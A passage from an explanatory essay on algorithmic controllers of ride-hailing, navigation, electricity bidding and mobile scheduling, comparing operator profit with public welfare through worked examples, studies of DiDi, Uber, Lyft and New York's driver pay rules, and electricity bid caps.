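# AI controllers of shared infrastructure: operator revenue and the public interest in ride-hailing, road traffic, electricity and bandwidth

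## What these controllers do and whose goals they serve

A controller is software that repeatedly decides, with little human input, how to use a shared resource. Ride-hailing companies use controllers to send cars to passengers. Navigation apps use them to pick roads, battery owners to sell power, and mobile networks to divide radio capacity among phones. The operator is the company or body that runs a controller and chooses its goal. Most operators are businesses, and their controllers also affect people who are not their customers, such as drivers waiting for a fare, residents of a street that has become a shortcut, and households paying an electricity bill.

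Every controller has an objective, which is the quantity its operator built it to maximize or minimize. It also has constraints, which are limits it must stay within even when they worsen the objective. A ride-hailing dispatcher's objective might be the number of completed trips, and one of its constraints is that it cannot assign the same car to two passengers at once.

These controllers use conventional optimisation, which calculates the best choice from a stated objective and known inputs, and machine learning, which fits a rule to data. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (Li, 2022) illustrates the difference with the shortest path across a network. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard optimisation procedure, calculates the path from a complete map. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that works by trial and error, can find the same path by exploring the network without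 a map. Commercial controllers mostly combine the two, using a learned model to make predictions and a conventional optimiser to make the decision.

### Four decisions

A ride-hailing dispatcher can reduce total waiting time by matching requests together instead of one at a time. In an invented example, Ana is two minutes from car 1 and three from car 2, while Ben is four minutes from car 1 and nine from car 2. If Ana asks first and gets the nearest car, Ben waits nine minutes and their combined wait is eleven. If the dispatcher matches both requests together, Ana gets car 2, Ben gets car 1, and their combined wait falls to seven minutes. Neither rider knows that Ana waited one minute longer so that Ben could wait five minutes less.

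The Chinese company DiDi solves a matching problem of this kind every two seconds, on a system that Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes. Each possible pairing of a driver with a request gets a score, roughly

$$\text{score} = p \times (w_1 \cdot \text{fare} + w_2 \cdot \text{future value} - w_3 \cdot \text{pickup penalty})$$

where *p* is the probability that the trip goes through, "future value" is the change in the driver's expected later income from ending up at the destination, and the *w*'s are weights that DiDi tunes. Learned models supply *p* and the future value. A conventional assignment algorithm then picks the set of pairings with the highest total. DiDi has since gone further: Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GenMatch*, present a single neural network, now in production, that takes in a whole batch of requests and drivers and outputs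 the assignment. Their objective is "business utility", which combines such things as completed trips, pickup time and platform revenue.

A navigation app chooses between routes, such as the motorway and a slightly shorter run through a suburb. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) explains how Google used trips its users drove to learn a penalty for each stretch of road, based on what drivers seem to care about, such as time, distance and road type. A conventional graph search then finds the route with the lowest total penalty. The learned penalties raised the share of suggested car routes that exactly matched the driver's own from about 43% to about 50%. The objective is to satisfy the preferences of the individual user asking for a route. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) says that routing each vehicle individually is standard across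 the top navigation products, and that optimising routes for the whole road system is "not yet present".

An autobidder is software that writes and submits a battery's bids to an electricity market. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) studies Australia's National Electricity Market, where an auction clears every five minutes. The battery's owner sets up to ten price levels the day before and can then move quantities of power between them until shortly before each auction. At six in the evening, the autobidder for a 100-megawatt battery might offer 30 megawatts at a price likely to win and the other 70 at a price too high for anyone to buy, which saves that energy for later. It bases its bids on price forecasts and the owner's settings, such as appetite for risk and the limits in the battery's warranty. The hard part is estimating the future value of stored energy.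 According to *A Decision-Focused Predict-then-Bid Framework for Strategic Energy Storage* (2025), traders often calculate this value with stochastic dynamic programming, a conventional method for planning under uncertainty.

The scheduler in a mobile network decides which phone to serve next. Longhi, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *TailO-RAN*, report that most commercial schedulers are variants of one conventional rule, proportional fairness. Each phone's priority is the data rate it requests divided by the average rate it has been getting. A phone that requests 20 megabits per second and has averaged 10 scores 2; a phone that requests 6 and has averaged 2 scores 3, and goes first. Its average then rises and its priority falls. *Blockchain-based Proportional Fair Scheduling for Multi-Operator O-RAN* (2026) gives the exact condition. A division of capacity $\mu^*$ among *N* users is proportionally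 fair if, for every other feasible division $\mu$,

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\mu_n - \mu_n^*}{\mu_n^*} \le 0$$

A division passes this test if no reallocation would produce total percentage gains larger than the total percentage losses. If cutting one phone's share by 10% would give another 20% more, for example, the division fails.

Mobile network schedulers are starting to use machine learning too. Ericsson (2026) announced in May that a neural network in its scheduler was predicting radio conditions on T-Mobile's live US network, and that download rates were up to 15% higher than with rule-based methods. T-Mobile was aiming for commercial use in the third quarter, according to Fierce Network's *T-Mobile fetes AI RAN innovation with Ericsson*.

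### Public welfare, and the operator's part of it

These objectives are hard to compare directly, so it helps to have one yardstick. Public welfare is the gains of users, workers and operator added together, less external costs:

$$W = U + L + \Pi - E$$

*U* is what the service is worth to its users, minus what they pay. *L* is what workers earn, minus what the work costs them, including their time. *Π* is the operator's profit. *E* is external cost, which falls on people outside the transaction, such as the cyclist behind an idling car.

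A fare rise of £1 on a trip that the passenger takes anyway moves £1 from *U* to *Π* and leaves *W* unchanged, because *W* does not measure distribution. Someone who thinks a pound matters more to a driver than to a shareholder can therefore consistently oppose a change that raises *W*, and some of the argument about ride-hailing pay is a disagreement about distribution.

A company running a controller for profit is pursuing *Π*, one term of the four. For any single decision, the change in welfare is

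$$\Delta W = \Delta \Pi + (\Delta U + \Delta L - \Delta E)$$

and the company has a direct reason to look only at $\Delta\Pi$. Often that does no harm. A dispatcher that shortens pickups saves passengers time, wastes less of the drivers' time and sells more trips, so the bracket is positive as well. Trouble starts when the bracket is negative and bigger than the profit. There is a mirror image, easier to overlook, in which a decision would help everyone else but costs the operator a little, and so never happens.

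The formula in the code is usually a proxy even for *Π*. DiDi's score counts fares and pickup distance. Google's road costs approximate *U* for one traveller at a time, and proportional fairness spreads *U* among subscribers. None of these formulas has a term for *E*. DiDi's score also omits the cost of a driver's time, since the learned value that Rawat describes counts an idle spell only as zero income.

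### When the two goals part

Profit and public welfare diverge under three conditions: external costs, market power, and information that only the operator holds. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines, EPA (2010), note that Circular A-4, the White House budget office's manual for regulators, discusses the same three as categories of market failure. The budget office replaced that 2003 manual two decades later, then reinstated it in February 2025, as *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* records. The agency's newer edition, EPA (2024), adds the overuse of common property. This category fits a crowded road well, though the crowding can also be treated as an external cost that each car imposes on the rest.

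People do too much of an activity when some of the harm falls on others. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) cites a simulation of San Francisco in which ride-hailing increased congestion, mainly because the cars covered about half their miles without a passenger. Navigation apps have more mixed effects. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) reports simulations of three cities in which wider use of the apps pushed traffic onto fewer roads but also cut carbon dioxide emissions when traffic was light.

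Market power is a seller's ability to move the market price to its own profit. It matters because competition normally stops a firm from gaining by serving people worse. Even a single battery can have some market power. Eschenbaum re-ran past auctions, each time lowering the offer price of one battery's held-back power to the going price. The most profitable such change shifted the regional price by $1.28 per megawatt-hour at the median and by more than $6 in the top tenth of cases, in a market that also contains gas and hydro plants.

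Private information is the least visible of the three. In the system that Liu and colleagues describe, DiDi has data on all open requests, available drivers and feasible pairings, and predicts who will accept and who will cancel. The driver gets an offer and decides whether to answer it. Drivers who cannot see how many other cars are nearby cannot tell whether another half hour of waiting is worth it, so they cannot punish a platform that wastes their time. But an information gap is not proof of a problem by itself. GLA Economics, the economics unit at London's city hall, points out in *The rationale for public sector intervention in the economy* that the overwhelming majority of markets work without everyone having perfect information.

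### An invented example: twenty more drivers

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a platform pays its drivers for trips but not for waiting. One evening it sends drivers a message about high demand, which brings 20 more of them onto the road for an hour. Cars arrive sooner, a benefit worth £50 to passengers after fares. The platform makes £15 more. Drivers as a group earn £35 more, but the 20 who joined each gave up an hour worth £12 to them, or £240 in total.

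| Term | Change |
|---|---|
| Passengers' gains (*U*) | +£50 |
| Drivers' extra pay (in *L*) | +£35 |
| Drivers' time (in *L*) | −£240 |
| Platform's profit (*Π*) | +£15 |
| External costs (*E*) | £0 |
| Public welfare (*W*) | −£140 |

The platform's figure goes up and welfare falls by £140. Adding a cost for the extra traffic would make it worse.

The 20 newcomers have reason to turn out even though they add only £35 to drivers' total earnings, because they also take trips from drivers already on the road. Suppose each newcomer earns £13, or £260 in all. Of that, £225 comes from trips the existing drivers would otherwise have made. Each newcomer ends the hour £1 better off than at home, while the existing drivers lose £225 between them. Only the operator, which gained £15, is in a position to see the full effect.

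If the platform had to make up the drivers' £205 shortfall itself, it would lose £190 on the same decision, and software with the same profit objective would not call those drivers out. The loss therefore arises because the drivers pay for waiting and the platform doesn't, and the optimiser may be working perfectly. The result also depends on what an hour of waiting is worth. Welfare breaks even at £5 an hour, and below that the extra cars are a good idea. Some drivers may value their time at less than £5 an hour if they are at home with the app open and nothing else to do.

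### System operators and traders

In electricity, the system operator and the market participants both run optimisers in the same auction, an arrangement that the other three cases mostly lack. The system operator keeps the grid in balance and has a public duty to do so economically. In the Australian market, this is the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO). Market participants are companies that trade on the system for their own profit. They submit offers, AEMO accepts the cheapest feasible combination, and the last offer it needs sets the price that every accepted seller in the region receives.

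A public objective doesn't guarantee a result in the public interest, though, because AEMO minimises the cost of the offers it receives, and traders write those offers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a region needs 100 megawatts. Older plants offer 80 at $40 per megawatt-hour, a battery can supply 20 from stored energy worth $60, and a gas plant will run for $150. If the battery offers all 20 at $60, the price is $60. If its autobidder instead offers 10 at $60 and the other 10 at $200, the cheapest combination AEMO's software can find includes 10 from the gas plant, and the price for everyone rises to $150. Over five minutes, buyers pay $750 more. Of that, the battery gains $75 and the older plants gain $600. The remaining $75 is wasted on running the gas plant while cheaper energy stays in the battery.

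Ride-hailing has no independent operator like AEMO. The platform matches riders with drivers and takes a cut of every match. Arora and Kreidieh observe that roads have historically had no equivalent of an air traffic control tower. A mobile company schedules data traffic on a network from which it earns revenue.

### Four positions

People who agree about all of this still disagree about the remedy. Some would let operators pursue revenue, because they think profit and public welfare already roughly align when customers and drivers can leave. Others would keep the controller's objective but have regulators limit prices, pay and bids. A third group would change the objective to include waiting time, congestion or other people's bills. A fourth would give drivers, residents and bill-payers access to the data and a say in the rules, because anyone else who writes a limit or an objective for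 them will be relying on the operator's word about what the system does.

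## The case for letting operators pursue revenue

The case is clearest for a battery. Suppose power costs $40 per megawatt-hour at noon and $150 at six in the evening, when a gas plant with that running cost is needed. A battery owner who buys a megawatt-hour at noon and sells it at six makes $110, ignoring storage losses. Generation costs rise by $40 at noon and fall by $150 at six, so society also gains $110, even though the autobidder's objective has no term for public welfare.

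The match is exact because the battery is too small to move the price and the price reflects the full cost of generation. Defenders of revenue goals think that competition and flexible prices bring other markets close enough to this. In ride-hailing, better matching wastes less time, which leaves more value for everyone to share. Higher fares bring out more cars when cars are scarce. A company that keeps too much for itself loses riders and drivers to competitors. In electricity, defenders can point to Australian wholesale prices, which fell as the number of batteries grew. They can also argue that a platform, unlike a regulator, can test a new rule on millions of trips within weeks.

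### DiDi's learned dispatcher

The best-documented gains from matching come from DiDi. *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning*, by Qin, Tang and colleagues, all DiDi employees, describes how the company's method changed. At first, DiDi broadcast each request to every driver within a set radius, and the first to accept got the trip. It then matched requests and drivers in batches, choosing the pairs with the shortest total pickup distance. That method ignores where a trip leaves the driver, and a quick pickup can be a poor choice if the ride ends in a suburb with few passengers.

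The learned dispatcher puts a number on this. DiDi divides the city into hexagons and the day into slots of a few minutes. For each place and time *s*, the software estimates a value *V(s)*, which is what a typical driver there can expect to collect in fares by the end of the day, counting later fares for slightly less. It learns these values from records of past trips. After a trip that takes a driver from *s* to *s′*, it makes a small correction:

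$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\text{fare} + \gamma^{t}\,V(s') - V(s)]$$

Here *t* is the time from accepting the trip to finishing it, *γ* is a discount factor slightly below one, and *α* sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimated value of the railway station at 5 pm is 60 yuan. A driver leaves from there, earns 25 yuan and ends up somewhere with a discounted value of 45 yuan. Together these make 70 yuan, so with *α* at 0.1 the estimate rises from 60 to 61.

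The dispatcher then scores every feasible pairing of a driver with a request:

$$\text{score} = \text{fare} + \gamma^{t}\,V(\text{destination on arrival}) - V(\text{driver's position now})$$

Suppose two drivers are free to serve the same 25-yuan trip. One is at the station, where the value is 60, and scores 25 + 45 − 60 = 10. The other is in a quiet suburb, where the value is 30, and scores 40, or slightly less because a longer pickup delays the fare. The dispatcher sends the suburban driver, so the passenger waits a little longer, and keeps the other driver at the station for the next request there. This happens because the score subtracts the value of the driver's current location. Qin and colleagues also regard the result as fairer to drivers stuck in poor locations.

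Finally, an assignment algorithm called the Hungarian method picks the best set of pairs. Qin and colleagues decided against scoring pairs by fare alone because DiDi's system would then have repeatedly passed over cheap, short trips whenever cars were scarce.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022), also from DiDi, reports a test of a later version. This version keeps one value per location, updates it every ten seconds through the day, and uses a weighted score of the same form as the one in Rawat's survey. The test compared it with a conventional dispatcher that did not look ahead, over two weeks in five cities. Each city switched between the two dispatchers every three hours, because they would have competed for the same cars if they had run at the same time.

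| City | Calls (millions) | Change in driver income | Change in share of requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (large) | 4.5 | +1.98% | +0.26% |
| II (large) | 6.1 | +1.26% | +0.68% |
| IV (medium) | 1.0 | +0.28% | +0.45% |
| V (small) | 0.5 | −0.74% | −0.82% |
| VI (small) | 0.2 | +0.15% | −1.10% |
| Weighted average | | +1.34% | +0.42% |

Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that small cities have too few cars and requests for looking ahead to help. They also think that switching between the old and new systems every three hours understates the benefit, because a driver the new system has positioned well may not benefit until the old one has taken over. When DiDi launched the new system fully in one large city in December 2021, they estimated an improvement of about 5.3% by comparing that city with 36 nearby ones. That figure combines several measures in an undisclosed way, so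 it can't be compared with the 1.3%.

Income rose about three times as much as completed requests did. If the two dispatchers faced similar requests, most of the extra money came from serving more expensive trips, and the rest from serving more people. Passengers with short trips may have gained nothing. The test measured income, completed requests and accepted requests, but not pickup times, which would be longer for a passenger sent the car from the suburb. The test therefore supports the claim that better matching increases the total benefit, at least in big cities, but it is weaker evidence that everyone shares in it.

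These results are from 2022. DiDi has since developed the system further, and by 2026 it was running GenMatch, a neural network whose objective can include platform revenue.

### The fixed-commission argument

DiDi's engineers describe their aim as maximising drivers' total income, which sounds generous for a company's dispatcher. It costs the company nothing, because in Qin and colleagues' account the driver gets a predetermined percentage of every fare. Let the take rate, the share of the fare that the platform keeps, be *τ* on every trip, and let *p* be the fare. Then

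$$\text{platform revenue} = \tau \sum p, \qquad \text{driver income} = (1-\tau)\sum p$$

The platform's revenue and the drivers' income are fixed shares of total fares, so any assignment of drivers to riders that maximises one also maximises the other. A 1.3% rise in total fares raises both by 1.3%. This is the best structural reason to trust a revenue goal in ride-hailing, and it doesn't depend on goodwill or regulation.

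The link no longer holds once the take rate varies by trip, because platform revenue is then the sum of *τp* with a different *τ* for each trip. Suppose a free driver could serve either a £20 trip on which the platform keeps 20% or an £18 trip on which it keeps 40%. The driver gets £16 and the platform £4 from the first trip, compared with £10.80 and £7.20 from the second. A dispatcher built to maximise platform revenue picks the second trip, which costs the driver £5.20 and reduces total fares. Uber replaced its nominal 25% commission in Britain with a variable one in 2023, according to the TUC, the British trade union federation.

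Variable commissions can benefit riders as well as the platform. In *Incentivizing flexible workers in the gig economy*, Selcuk and Gokpinar model a city where some areas attract too few drivers. With a fixed commission, the platform can draw drivers there only by raising the fare, which also puts off riders. With a flexible one, it can raise the driver's share without raising the fare. In their model, this produces more matches, higher profit and greater consumer surplus than a fixed commission. But a platform that can pay drivers more where they are scarce can also pay them less wherever they would accept less, and an outsider who sees only that the commission varies can't tell which it is doing.

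Even a fixed commission aligns the platform only with drivers' total income before costs. Qin and colleagues assume a fixed number of drivers working fixed hours, but if a platform can bring more drivers onto the road, total income can rise while each driver earns less per hour, as in the invented example of an evening with twenty extra cars.

Competition may push a platform back towards a fixed share. In February 2024 the US company Lyft began guaranteeing drivers in its major markets at least 70% of what their riders paid each week, after external fees such as taxes. When Lyft has to top up a driver's pay to meet the guarantee, it keeps 30% of that week's total however it split each fare, so it gains nothing by steering that driver towards trips on which it takes a larger share. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) uses data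 on 47 million rides to compare Los Angeles with two neighbouring markets that got the guarantee three months later. Drivers worked between 8.6% and 33.3% more hours for Lyft, depending on the statistical model. They earned more per hour and per trip, more riders opened the app, and Lyft's own earnings did not suffer.

Lyft supplied the data but did not pay for the research. Li and colleagues conclude that a pay floor set by the platform could replace a legal minimum wage. The results don't fully support this, because Lyft also began showing drivers the split of each fare at the same time. In preliminary work, they found larger responses among drivers who also used other apps, which suggests that drivers moved some of the extra hours from Lyft's competitors. That is a success for Lyft, and defenders of revenue-seeking operators see it as healthy competition, but the gain to drivers across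 the whole market would be smaller than the gain at Lyft.

### What surge pricing does

When a concert ends and thousands of people open a ride-hailing app, the few available cars go to whoever is nearest if fares stay at their usual level. Surge pricing multiplies the fare until fewer people request a ride, and the higher fare gives drivers elsewhere a reason to come.

Uber's own illustration is weak. *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, compares a sold-out concert in New York, where surge pricing kept the average wait to 2.6 minutes, with a New Year's Eve when the surge system failed and estimated waits reached 8 minutes. The two nights differed in far more than pricing, and Hall and Kendrick worked for Uber (Fortune, 2015). *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners*, which Uber hosts on its website, has a better design because it uses a fault that hid the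 map of surge prices from some drivers in ten cities. Seeing the map accounted for between 10% and 60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves, and it drew them towards areas with higher prices.

Over a longer period, drivers respond to higher fares strongly enough to undo their own gain. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, studied changes in Uber's base fares in 36 US cities from 2014 to 2017. Hall and Knoepfle were Uber employees and shareholders. After a 10% fare increase, drivers at first earned more per hour, so they worked more hours, while riders took fewer trips. The share of working time that drivers spent carrying passengers fell by about 7%. Within roughly eight weeks, hourly earnings were only 0.7% above their old level, a difference that could be due to chance. Riders waited about 6% less time, but were probably worse off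 overall because of the higher price.

A short surge during a real shortage should leave fewer cars idle than these lasting changes to the ordinary fare did. Still, the study supports only half of the defenders' case. Higher fares do increase supply, but after two months drivers have lost most of the benefit because they spend more time waiting.

Castillo (2025), in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, offers the fullest accounting of surge pricing itself. The data came from Uber, though Castillo is an academic and the sole author. Castillo (2020), an earlier draft with the same title, sets out the design. It covers about half a million trips in central Houston in March and April 2017, when Uber was the only ride-hailing platform there and took a commission of 24% to 28%. Castillo estimated how riders respond to prices and waiting, and how drivers decide when to work and where to go. The resulting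 model simulates the same city with a single multiplier at all hours, at a level that Uber would choose. The published figures, per $100 of fares, are:

| | Effect of surge pricing |
|---|---|
| Riders | +$3.57 |
| Drivers | −$0.98 |
| Uber's current profit | −$0.50 |
| Total welfare | +$2.15 |

Riders at every income level gain, and drivers who work long hours lose most, especially women. The draft gives three reasons why riders gain and drivers lose. First, surge pricing saves time for both, but a rider hurrying to an airport values ten minutes much more than a driver earning little above the minimum wage does. Second, surge pricing gives scarce cars to the riders who will pay most for them, while drivers care little which rider they get. Third, it lets Uber charge less on average. With a single price, Uber would have to keep fares high all day to avoid running out of nearby cars at busy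 times, and drivers would get a share of those high fares.

Drivers were similarly divided in two Chinese cities, where Tang's *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?* found that full-time drivers earned 7.8% less per week under surge pricing, while part-timers worked 17% more hours and earned 21.3% more. Defenders can fairly claim that surge pricing raises total welfare, but the gain is about 2% of fares. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that everybody wins, which Olin Business School's *Research finds Uber’s surge pricing benefits customers and drivers* (2017) drew from a theoretical model. Castillo notes in a draft that this model omits the difficulty of matching riders with nearby cars, which drives the Houston result.

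Estimates of what riders gain from having the service at all are much larger. Cohen, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, used the way Uber rounded its surge multiplier. In an example from Marginal Revolution's *What is the social value of Uber?* (2016), 1.249 was rounded to 1.2 and 1.251 to 1.3, so riders in nearly identical conditions saw different prices. Cohen and colleagues used almost 50 million sessions in four US cities to estimate how many riders drop out as the price rises, and from that what a ride is worth to those who stay. They found that each dollar spent produced $1.60 of consumer surplus, the value to riders beyond what they pay. By this estimate, a $10 ride is worth $26 to the average rider, and UberX, Uber's standard service, produced about $6.8 billion of surplus across the United States in 2015.

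Two of the five co-authors were Uber economists, as UChicago News reported. Lam and Liu (2017), in *Demand and Consumer Surplus in the On-demand Economy*, used prices and waiting times from Uber and Lyft and public data on taxis and transit to estimate a lower figure for New York City, 72 cents per dollar, which is still a large benefit. Both figures estimate *U*, the riders' part of public welfare, and exclude drivers' time and the cost to other road users. They are good evidence against banning ride-hailing but provide little evidence about whether its software should have a different objective.

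### Rivals, exit and people outside the deal

Critics of this position first object that it relies on competition. It assumes that people will leave a platform that treats them badly, but many cities have only one or two big platforms. Castillo acknowledges in the draft that a study of Houston under a single platform cannot show how competition would change the results. In the review *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation*, Hall (2026) observes that most theoretical work on taxing and regulating these platforms assumes a monopoly, while actual competition varies between cities and over time. This Hall is an economist at the University of Alabama, not the Hall employed by Uber.

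Defenders can answer with the same Houston study. Castillo found in the draft that Uber's general price level was well below the one that would have maximised its short-run profit, and at the level that was best for riders. He interprets this as Uber giving up current profit to keep customers for the future, even though it had no rival app in Houston and competed only with taxis and people driving themselves. This is a serious reply, but it depends on how much a company still has to gain from growth, and data from 2017 can't settle what a mature platform would do. It also concerns only riders, and Uber's restraint on fares in Houston came partly at drivers' expense.

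It is harder to say whether drivers can protect themselves by leaving. According to Hall's review, drivers typically work for more than one platform, and riders can switch easily. The review also cites an estimate that the median Uber driver's labour supply elasticity is 1.92, compared with a more typical 0.31, so a 10% cut in pay would reduce that driver's hours by about 19%. A platform that underpaid drivers would soon be short of cars. Selcuk and Gokpinar cite an Uber report in which about half of new drivers left within a year.

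None of this proves that drivers have good alternatives. By the textbook formula for a dominant employer, an elasticity of 1.92 would still let a platform hold pay to about two-thirds of what an hour's driving brings in, although total supply responds more to pay than one driver's hours do, because other drivers join and leave. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle mention bonuses for completing a set number of rides in a week. A driver close to such a target has a reason to stay on one app even when another is offering better trips. Someone who bought a car for this work would also find it much harder to change occupations than to change apps.

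Competition does not protect people outside the transaction, such as a cyclist or bus passenger held up by empty cars, because they cannot take their custom elsewhere. Defenders dispute the size of this harm. Hall's review reports a 2026 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, in which ride-hailing's average effects on congestion, public transport use and road deaths were all close to zero and statistically insignificant. Estimates of the effect on travel times ranged from a 4.5% reduction to a 29% increase. An average near zero is consistent with serious congestion in some cities and relief in others. It is therefore a reason to doubt a general case for intervention, but it does not help a city at the bad end of the range.

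Defenders also propose charging operators for the harm and leaving the software's objective alone. If an operator had to pay for every mile its cars drove on a crowded road, with or without a passenger, software built to maximise profit would cut empty miles. Existing taxes rarely work this way. Hall's review cites a count of 51 ride-hailing taxes in the United States, of which 76% are levied per ride, and a per-ride tax costs the same whether the car drove one empty mile to the pickup or five. The proposal also concedes part of the defenders' original position, because a public authority would have to set the charge, and to set it well would need data on traffic and empty cars that the platforms hold.

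## The case for outside limits on prices, pay and bids

A regulator can leave a controller's objective alone and put a limit on the results. The company still maximises profit, but within a constraint that it did not choose:

$$\text{maximise } \Pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{driver's pay for each trip} \ge \text{legal minimum}$$

Outside limits are attractive because a regulator can enforce them without understanding the software. DiDi now assigns drivers with a neural network, and an outsider would struggle to work out why it sent one car rather than another. But anyone with the trip record can check whether the driver received the minimum pay. The same check will work after the company next upgrades its software, whereas a rule about the code would need rewriting.

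Regulators have long governed electricity, gas and water monopolies in this way, setting the price a company may charge and leaving its managers to run the plant. If the price stays fixed for several years, the company keeps whatever it saves, so it still has a reason to cut costs while customers are protected. Supporters see no reason to treat a dispatcher or an autobidder differently. Regulators can also set a limit without having to agree on the ideal objective.

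### New York's pay formula

New York City has applied a limit of this kind to ride-hailing since February 2019. Its Taxi and Limousine Commission sets a minimum payment to the driver for every trip that Uber or Lyft dispatches. Within the city, the formula is

$$\text{minimum pay} = \frac{m}{u_d} \times \text{miles} + \frac{t}{u_t} \times \text{minutes}$$

where *m* covers the cost of running the car and *t* pays for the driver's time. The divisors are utilisation rates, which here count only travel with a passenger in the car: *u_t* is the share of drivers' working time, and *u_d* the share of the miles they drive while working.

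Dividing by utilisation pays drivers for the time between trips. In an example from the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025), drivers are logged in for two million hours and have a passenger for one million, so utilisation is 50% and a trip worth $20 on miles and minutes alone pays $40. In the earlier invented example, a platform called out twenty extra drivers because their waiting cost it nothing. Under New York's formula, more waiting lowers utilisation and raises the minimum for every trip. The Center for New York City Affairs' *Revised Expense Model* lists keeping the number of drivers in line with demand among the policy's aims.

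The rates in force since 1 March 2026 are $1.283 a mile and $0.681 a minute with the division already done, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Minimum High-Volume For-Hire Driver Pay Rates to Increase 3.36%* (2026). For a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes, the minimum is

$$7.5 \times \$1.283 + 30 \times \$0.681 = \$30.05$$

Without the division it would be about $17.48. The payment for time is $40.86 per hour with a passenger. A driver who has a passenger for 53.3% of the shift, the figure that the formula uses, therefore gets about $21.78 per hour worked, plus the payment for miles. Fortune's *New York Makes Uber and Lyft Pay a $17.22 an Hour Minimum* (2018) reported that the city's original target was $17.22 an hour after expenses.

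The taxi commission can set these rates without studying dispatch software, but it must estimate what a driver's car costs, and the companies contest the estimate. An economist working for the commission put the cost of acquiring a car at 28 cents a mile for drivers who own one. A consultancy paid by Uber put it at 13.8 cents. When Uber and Lyft objected that an old car keeps some resale value, the commission lowered its overall figure for running a standard car from 87.1 to 85 cents a mile.

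### The lockouts

Until 2025, a small fall in the share of working time that drivers spent with passengers could sharply raise the minimum pay set by the formula. Each January the taxi commission calculated this share for the previous year, counting both companies' drivers together. If the share was at least 53%, the formula used 58% for the following year. Otherwise it used the actual share. A fall from 53% to 52.9% would thus have changed the divisor from 0.58 to 0.529 and raised the minimum for every trip by nearly 10% for a year. From May 2023 to April 2024, the last twelve months without lockouts, the actual share was 53.3%.

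In 2019 and again in 2024, Uber and Lyft locked drivers out of their apps, some of them mid-shift. Suppose 100 drivers log in for an hour and spend a total of 52 hours with passengers, which makes utilisation 52%. If the company locks out five idle drivers, utilisation rises to 54.7% (52 hours out of 95), even though the drivers have carried no extra passengers. The five drivers may still be waiting in their cars for work, but the calculation no longer includes that time.

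David Do, then the city's taxi commissioner, told a public meeting in March 2025 that the main purpose of the lockouts was to artificially inflate the utilisation rate and avoid paying drivers, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Driver lockouts and proposed rule changes* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *NYC Regulator to Clamp Down on Uber, Lyft Driver Lockouts* (2024) reports that the companies told drivers the city's pay rule was the cause. An Uber spokesman later called tying pay automatically to utilisation "a model that just doesn't work", according to Transport Topics' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance*. By then Uber had stopped taking on new drivers and was keeping a waitlist to control supply.

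Both sides accept that the formula rewarded a company for shutting out idle drivers, but they disagree about who was responsible for there being so many. The taxi commission says the companies had kept recruiting for years without enough trips to keep drivers busy. The study behind the original rule predicted that they would raise utilisation by recruiting less and promoting shared rides. But shared rides fell by about 95% after February 2019, a period that includes the pandemic. Neither company could easily avoid shutting out drivers if the other did it, because the excluded drivers would switch to its app and add to its idle time.

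In June 2025 the taxi commission voted to change the rule. The formula now uses fixed rates, 53.3% for time and 68.5% for distance, and the commission can change them only through a public rulemaking. A company must give a driver 72 hours' notice before restricting access on a given day. Once a driver has logged in, the company must keep the app open to that driver for 16 hours, except in cases such as misconduct, a lapsed licence or excessive cancellations. Each breach carries a $500 fine. The companies must also report why a driver became unavailable, and one of the permitted reasons is "supply management".

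Drivers' pay rose less than the announcement suggested. The commission described the change as a rise of about 5% on 2024 rates, but most of that had already come with the inflation adjustment in March 2025. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Pay Rates* puts the minimum for the same 7.5-mile, 30-minute trip at $28.76 in July 2025 and $29.08 in August, an increase of about 1%. The payment per mile fell from $1.414 to $1.241, so the minimum fell for any trip averaging more than about 19 miles an hour.

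The repair also weakened the part of the formula that made companies pay for waiting. If an influx of new drivers now pushed utilisation down to 45%, the payment for time would drop from $21.78 to $18.39 per hour worked until the commission voted again. Uber told Transport Topics that it expected no more lockouts. The floor's effect on drivers' incomes is less clear. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *License Pause Report* (2026) puts median weekly earnings before expenses between roughly $1,100 and $1,400 in the year to January 2026, much the same as since 2021, although the city has raised the rates several times since then. Weekly earnings also depend on how many hours people drive, so these figures can't show the effect of the floor alone.

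### Capping electricity bids

Electricity markets apply limits much faster. When a transmission constraint stops cheap power from reaching an area, the few plants inside it may be able to charge almost anything. PJM, the system operator for 13 US states and the District of Columbia, uses software that checks for this and can replace a high offer before it sets the price. Britain instead relies on a regulator to police its limit on bid prices behind transmission constraints.

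The check is the three-pivotal-supplier test, and its current wording is in PJM's *Compliance Filing to Provide Prior Notice of May 26, 2026 Effective Date* (2026). The software adds up the supply that could relieve the constraint, takes away the seller under test and the two largest other sellers, and compares what remains with the need. In an invented example, an area needs 100 megawatts from four local sellers:

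| Seller | Available supply | Cost-based offer, per MWh | Market-based offer, per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 60 MW | $30 | $30 |
| Birch | 40 MW | $80 | $80 |
| Cedar | 30 MW | $55 | $75 |
| Dogwood | 20 MW | $40 | $40 |

To test Cedar, the software removes Cedar's 30 megawatts along with Ash's 60 and Birch's 40:

$$150 - (30 + 60 + 40) = 20 < 100$$

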